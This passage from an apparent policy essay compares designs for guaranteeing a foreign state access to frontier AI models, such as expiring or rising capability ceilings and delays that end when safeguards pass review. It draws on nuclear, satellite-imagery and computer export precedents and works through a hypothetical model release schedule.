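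The criteria made the rules clearer but didn't end the dispute. Argentina and Brazil, group members that hadn't accepted the Additional Protocol, secured a clause that recognised their regional inspection system until they did. India, which has never joined the NPT, complained that the criteria took back part of an exemption it had won in 2008. Non-aligned states continued to argue that export restrictions conflicted with Article IV. Suppliers also kept the right to weigh other factors, so a state could meet every written condition and still be refused.

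Despite this resentment, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though they credit alliances as well as civilian nuclear help for this restraint. Some of the studies they cite find that states receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons.

The long survival of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some reason to think that states will tolerate narrow, stable restrictions such as domain rules, but much less reason to think they would tolerate a capability ceiling. A state without enrichment technology could still buy fuel and run reactors, so it lost only part of the civilian benefit, and the withheld technologies changed slowly. A ceiling on AI models would withhold medical and commercial uses along with dangerous ones, and the gap between permitted and frontier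 models would grow each year.

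## Designs that combine ceilings, delays and domain rules

A ceiling leaves the recipient further behind every year, while a delay obliges the supplier to hand over every model eventually, however dangerous. Two states that disliked both outcomes could combine the rules. They could let a ceiling expire unless the supplier renews it, or raise it as similar models become available elsewhere. They could also briefly delay models above a capability threshold instead of withholding them indefinitely, or release a delayed model only once its safeguards pass a test. Governments and companies have tried a version of each, although never as part of a bargain in which another state gave up building frontier models.

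### A ceiling that expires unless renewed

The United States has regulated commercial satellite images with ceilings, delays and mixtures of the two. The main measure is resolution. At 0.5 metres, each pixel covers a square half a metre wide. Cole (2001), in *Space*, reported that the government had licensed Space Imaging to sell images this sharp, the first that the public could buy. The only restriction was a 24-hour delay between taking an image and delivering it, to stop anyone using fresh images to target American forces.

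The government also capped resolution at 0.5 metres until June 2014, according to Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014). It then let DigitalGlobe immediately sell the sharpest images from its existing satellites, at 0.41 metres. Defense Daily adds that the company could sell images at 0.25 metres six months after launching its next satellite. The new permission therefore combined a higher ceiling with a delay.

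Many remote sensing licence conditions had no end date until the Commerce Department rewrote its regulations in 2020. The department's licensing agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explained the change in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Foreign companies had exceeded some of the American limits, so the US government would have to learn to operate under satellites that took sharper images anyway. NOAA wanted restrictions to last long enough for the government to adapt, and then end.

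The current regulation, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020), lets the Defense or State Department request temporary conditions on a company's satellite if it can collect data that nobody else offers. The conditions initially last up to a year from the day the government first gets data good enough to judge the system. The Commerce Department can extend them twice, by up to a year each time, and after that only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks.

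A condition must also address a "specific and compelling" risk, be effective against it, and be the least restrictive way to do so. These tests are weaker than they look, because the Commerce Department must accept the requesting department's judgement on them unless it escalates the dispute.

The first conditions ran out on July 19, 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) reports that NOAA removed 39 of them and kept a small number at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again every year. SpaceNews reported that the radar company Umbra could immediately sell images at 16-centimetre resolution instead of 25. NOAA didn't disclose which restrictions remained or which companies they affected.

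I read this as a fairly good result for expiry dates, because most of the restrictions ended without anyone having to prove that they had become unnecessary. But the conditions lapsed one day short of three years after the new regulations took effect, so the one-year limit had in practice become three years.

In an access guarantee, the clock could run separately for each withheld model. Let *E* be the longest time for which the supplier may withhold a model, including renewals. In the notation used for the plain rules, the recipient's best model at time *T* then has capability

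*max(min(c(T), k), c(T − E))*

If each model's restriction expires after *E* months, the recipient always gets the better of what a plain ceiling and a plain *E*-month delay would allow. For example, the frontier crossed OpenAI's High threshold for cyber in February 2026. On the earlier projection, a permanent ceiling at that threshold would leave the recipient about 26 ECI points behind by October 2027, but the gap would be about 14 points if each restriction expired after 12 months. In October 2026, before any restriction had expired, the gap would be 12 points with or without expiry, compared with 17 under a plain 12-month delay.

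If the supplier may renew without limit, *E* has no upper bound and the rule is in effect a permanent ceiling that the supplier has to keep renewing. The satellite rule allows renewal after three years, but only if a cabinet member signs it. An access guarantee could copy that, but it would need shorter periods, because three years at the current pace of progress is about 42 ECI points.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the reason for delay. A day-old image of a warship is much less useful for targeting it, but a year-old model helps as much with a pathogen as it did when it was new. The US government could also adapt to sharper images largely by changing its own operations, for example by hiding equipment, while defences against a dangerous model depend on software maintainers, hospitals and health agencies in many countries.

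The companies that wanted the satellite restrictions removed were also American and could lobby. When NOAA proposed a milder reform in 2019, they objected that it was still too strict, and NOAA rewrote it. A recipient state would have to rely on companies in the supplier state to lobby for it, and they would do so only for markets worth the effort.

Events in 2026 also show how easily a government can lengthen a delay in a crisis. After the war with Iran began on February 28, the American satellite company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that Planet extended the delay to two weeks on March 10. On April 4, the company told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, going back to March 9. According to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war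 images* (2026), the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this.

The 2020 regulations already allow emergency orders to limit imaging, but they exempt companies whose images are also available from foreign sources. A request to every provider also covers the exempt companies. An access guarantee would face the same pressure, and an expiry date in the text offers little protection if companies comply with requests made outside the text.

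### A ceiling that rises with what is available elsewhere

American satellite licences also contain an adjustable ceiling. A company may not distribute images of Israel sharper than those the Secretary of Commerce has listed as commercially available. When competitors elsewhere start selling sharper images, the Secretary can raise the limit without anyone deciding that such images have become less dangerous.

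The controls on exporting computers in the 1990s worked in a similar way, although officials had to decide on each increase in the limit. The United States measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. The government raised that limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 28,000 in 2000 and to 85,000 in January 2001. In January 2002 it announced a limit of 190,000, which was 27 times the 1996 limit and meant that the limit had doubled about every 15 months on average.

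Officials had to keep raising the limit because ordinary commercial machines were catching up. Buyers could also freely import slower computers and connect several into a faster one. Congress slowed the process in 1997 by giving itself 180 days to review each increase for these countries, a period it later cut to 60. If an AI agreement allowed six months to review each increase, the frontier would move by about seven ECI points during each review.

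The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to make such increases automatic. The Commerce Department announced it in January 2025, with controls on chips and on the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule left out open-weight models. National Law Review explains that it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, so the limit would rise as developers published larger models.

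Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody learned whether the floating limit worked. A recipient might conclude that a rule made by one administration can disappear under the next before it has any effect.

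A rising ceiling suits an access guarantee because the supplier stops withholding models once withholding them prevents little harm. If *k*₀ is the original ceiling and *O* is the best open-weight model, the rising ceiling is max(*k*₀, *O*). The gap then can't exceed the lag of open-weight models, so it no longer grows without limit. In the example of a ceiling at High for cyber, the ceiling would have risen in July 2026, when Kimi K3 overtook GPT-5.2 Pro.

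But this formula also makes the guarantee nearly worthless. The guarantee adds *G − O*, and if the ceiling only keeps up with open-weight models, that difference is zero from the day those models pass *k*₀. NOAA saw that sellers face the same problem. If it relaxed a restriction only after foreign competitors had caught up, American companies could at best match them.

The two states could fix this by adding a margin *m*, so that the ceiling is max(*k*₀, *O + m*). At the current pace, a lag of four to eight months puts open-weight models about five to nine points behind the frontier. A margin of three points would give the recipient more capable models than it could download and still let the supplier hold back the last two to six points. But the supplier would have to agree to share models somewhat more dangerous than any that are freely available.

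Choosing a measure is harder for AI than it was for satellites or computers. An exporter could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design. The AI Diffusion Rule used training computation, which is a poor measure of danger when some developers get much more out of the same computation than others. An inefficient open-weight model could have raised the limit without offering any new capability. A general index has a related fault, since an open-weight model can catch up in science while it is still far behind in hacking. A rising ceiling for cyber should therefore be tied to the hacking scores of open-weight models, and one for biology to tests of how much those models help with biological work.

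This rule also gives foreign developers influence over what the supplier must share. A Chinese laboratory that published a dangerous model would raise the ceiling for every recipient of American models. The supplier might object that one reckless release is a poor reason for another, especially because it can monitor use of its own interface and nobody can monitor a downloaded model. But that difference favours raising the ceiling, because it makes the recipient's users safer on the supplier's model than on the open one.

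### A threshold that starts a short delay

A supplier could also deliver models below the threshold immediately and models above it after a set number of weeks. This is equivalent to a ceiling that expires and is never renewed. The practical difference is that the delay can be shorter, because it only has to last long enough for some specific defensive work.

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has this structure, although it concerns access for the US government and its partners, not for foreign states. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to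 other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

It also assigns the government work to do during that time. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to use AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

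Officials and companies bargained over the length. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The final 30 days is closer to what industry wanted, and is about half the time an average patch takes to reach users. The two sides of an access guarantee would bargain in much the same way, and might again settle on a length that has little to do with how long defenders need.

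With a short delay, mistakes about the threshold do the recipient little harm. A permanent ceiling denies it every harmless model that the test wrongly flags, while a 30-day delay only holds each one back for a month. The supplier can therefore set a strict threshold without doing much damage, but the recipient still gets every dangerous model after a month.

A classified threshold would be a poor model for a treaty. A recipient couldn't predict which releases the supplier would hold back, or check afterwards whether the supplier had applied the threshold fairly. RUSI asks what recourse people have if they fall on the wrong side of such a threshold. The order gives them none, since it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. OpenAI cooperated by limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, but TechCentral reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the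 idea of the government picking the customers", although he supported extensive safety testing.

The order's 30 days come before general release, so customers in the United States wait too. An access guarantee that counts from general release would add a further delay, and a long US government review would push back the recipient's date without breaking the agreement. To prevent this, the agreement could count the delay from the day trusted partners get the model, or set a deadline for access measured from that day.

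### A delay that ends when safeguards pass a test

Under all three combinations so far, the supplier could deliver a model whose safeguards don't work. Under the remaining option, the supplier sets an expected delivery date but may postpone it until the model's safeguards pass testing.

Anthropic did roughly this on November 30, 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed its newest model for six weeks, until January 11, 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company also restricted its own employees' use of the model.

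This follows the danger more closely than a fixed date does, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its filters. Amodei makes a similar argument about incentives for pausing training and deployment until safeguards are ready, rather than limiting computing power. He says such pauses reward companies for building safer technology.

That incentive works because Anthropic loses sales every week the model stays off the market. Under an access guarantee, the supplier could sell a model at home while its safeguards for foreign users remained "not ready". The company would lose only the recipient's business, and a government that wants to stay ahead would lose nothing. The simplest remedy is to treat safeguards that are good enough for ordinary customers in the supplier state as good enough for ordinary users in the recipient state. Where the recipient does present a special risk, the supplier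 could pay a rebate for each month of delay past the expected date.

Anthropic's condition is also too vague for a treaty, since only the company can say when the condition is met. Amodei suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre to determine when a pause is warranted. A recipient is unlikely to see an agency of the supplier's government as neutral, so the agreement would need a written test and an outside evaluator.

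Even a fair test makes delivery harder to predict. Suppose the evaluator reviews the model every six weeks, and the model has an independent 50% chance of passing each review. The average wait is 12 weeks, and there is about a 6% chance that the model is still withheld after 24. If the chance of passing is only 20%, the average wait rises to 30 weeks and the chance that the model is still withheld after 24 rises to about 41%. A ministry can plan around a fixed wait of 12 or 30 weeks, but it would struggle if it knew only the odds of delivery by a given date. The two states could set a latest delivery date, but the supplier might then have to deliver a model that had failed every review, which I doubt any supplier would accept for weapons-relevant biology.

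### One model under a combined schedule

These pieces fit together if each domain gets the rule that suits its danger. The intervals below are only illustrative.

| Field | When the recipient gets access | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday and clinical health | On general release | Nothing |
| General use | Two months later | Nothing |
| Cyber | Six months after general release | An open-weight model that matches it in hacking tests brings the date forward |
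| Weapons-relevant biology | After the safeguards pass a review | A failed review means waiting six months for the next one |

The cyber and biology rows each apply only to models that test above a threshold in that field. In these rows, "access" means the help that comparable users in the supplier state get, so nobody is promised a model without safeguards. For biology, the comparable users are approved laboratories that work on subjects such as virology and toxicology.

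Consider an invented model, Larch, which goes on general release on March 1, 2027.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Tests place Larch above the thresholds for cyber and biology | An independent evaluator |
| March 1, 2027 | Hospitals and clinics in the recipient state get Larch, with filters for cyber and biology | The company chooses the release date; the recipient's health ministry has already submitted a list of institutions, which the supplier state has approved |
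| May 1, 2027 | Everyone else in the recipient state gets the same filtered version | Nobody, because the date is fixed |
| August 1, 2027 | The extra cyber filters come off a month early, because an open-weight model published in July has matched Larch | The evaluator, using the agreed hacking tests |
| September 1, 2027 | The biology safeguards fail their first review | The evaluator |
| March 1, 2028 | They pass the second, and approved laboratories get access | The evaluator judges the safeguards; the supplier state approves the laboratories |

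The biology review needs an exact standard. Suppose the agreement requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of disguised dangerous requests get through. The evaluator can establish this by testing about 300 requests, if none succeeds. Six of 300 succeed in September and none in March, so the model meets the standard only in March.

Even good safeguards could fail this test by chance. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, at least one of 300 requests would get through in about 26% of reviews, and the laboratories would have to wait another six months. The evaluator could reduce that risk by sending more requests and tolerating a few failures. It should also let experts search freely for weaknesses, because a fixed set of requests measures only the average failure rate, while a real attacker keeps trying new wordings until one works.

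### Whether the combination is worth its complexity

On the day of release, the recipient knows two delivery dates exactly and the latest possible date for cyber. This schedule is nearly as predictable as a plain delay and much more predictable than a plain ceiling. Only biology has no final date, but the recipient knows when each review will take place, so its laboratories at least know when to decide whether to make other plans.

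NOAA's experience with satellite licences suggests that such deadlines need careful drafting. NOAA has to decide on a licence within 60 days of receiving a complete application, and it usually does. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), it had issued ten of that year's 11 new licences on time. But companies complained that the consultation before the 60 days begin was opaque and could take any length of time. If the biology review began only when the supplier declared its safeguards ready, the supplier could meet every deadline and still delay for years. The deadline should therefore run from general release.

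In biology, where the danger lasts longest, the schedule is safer than a plain six-month delay. It also improves on a plain ceiling by ending restrictions that no longer prevent much. Its weak point is the period from May to August, when everyone in the recipient state has Larch and only filters block its hacking capabilities. If the filters fail, the cyber delay is in effect two months. A cautious supplier could withhold all advanced coding until the cyber date, but that would remove much of what the recipient's software companies want.

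Verification takes considerably more work under a combined design. Under a plain delay, the recipient checks the release date and the identity of the delivered model. Under the combined design, the evaluator also has to apply two thresholds, compare Larch with open-weight models and review the biology safeguards, while the recipient tests whether its hospitals get the same quality as hospitals in the supplier state. Someone also has to check that hospital accounts belong to hospitals. Even if they do, a hospital's accountants and programmers could use Larch for general work two months before anyone else, and a national health service is often among a country's largest employers.

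The evaluator's work also accumulates. If the supplier's companies release a stronger model every two months and each takes a year to pass its biology review, about six models will be waiting to pass at any time. The recipient's doctors will be using the newest model, its offices the previous one, its programmers a model three releases old for cyber tasks, and its virologists one six releases old. The evaluator could save time by reviewing the safeguards as a system and retesting them only briefly on each new model, which would be reasonable as long as the new model was not much better at evading them.

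A recipient's willingness to accept the schedule would depend partly on how much better the supplied models are than open-weight ones. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay amounts to a little over two points, while open-weight models trail the frontier by about five to nine. General users would therefore have a model roughly two to seven points better than any they could download, and doctors would have a larger advantage. The strongest objections would again come from the security ministries, because banks and power companies would wait five or six months for the cyber help that similar organisations in the supplier state had from the start. The supplier could give vetted defenders access in March, as earlier evidence on patching suggests it should, but someone would then have to approve and check another list of users.

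Each added clause also gives the better-staffed side another chance to win a dispute over its meaning. The supplier will employ specialists in hacking tests and biosecurity, while a small recipient may have to rely on the evaluator for expertise in both. This is a reason to remove provisions that achieve little.

The general two-month delay is the best candidate to drop. It gives the supplier's companies a small head start and some time to watch for misuse, but the filters and the separate rules for cyber and biology provide most of the protection. Without the delay, the whole recipient state would get the filtered model on March 1, so the hospitals wouldn't need separate accounts and nobody would have to stop their accountants from using Larch early. A supplier that cares mainly about misuse would lose little by dropping the delay, so a refusal would give the recipient some evidence that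 the supplier has other motives.
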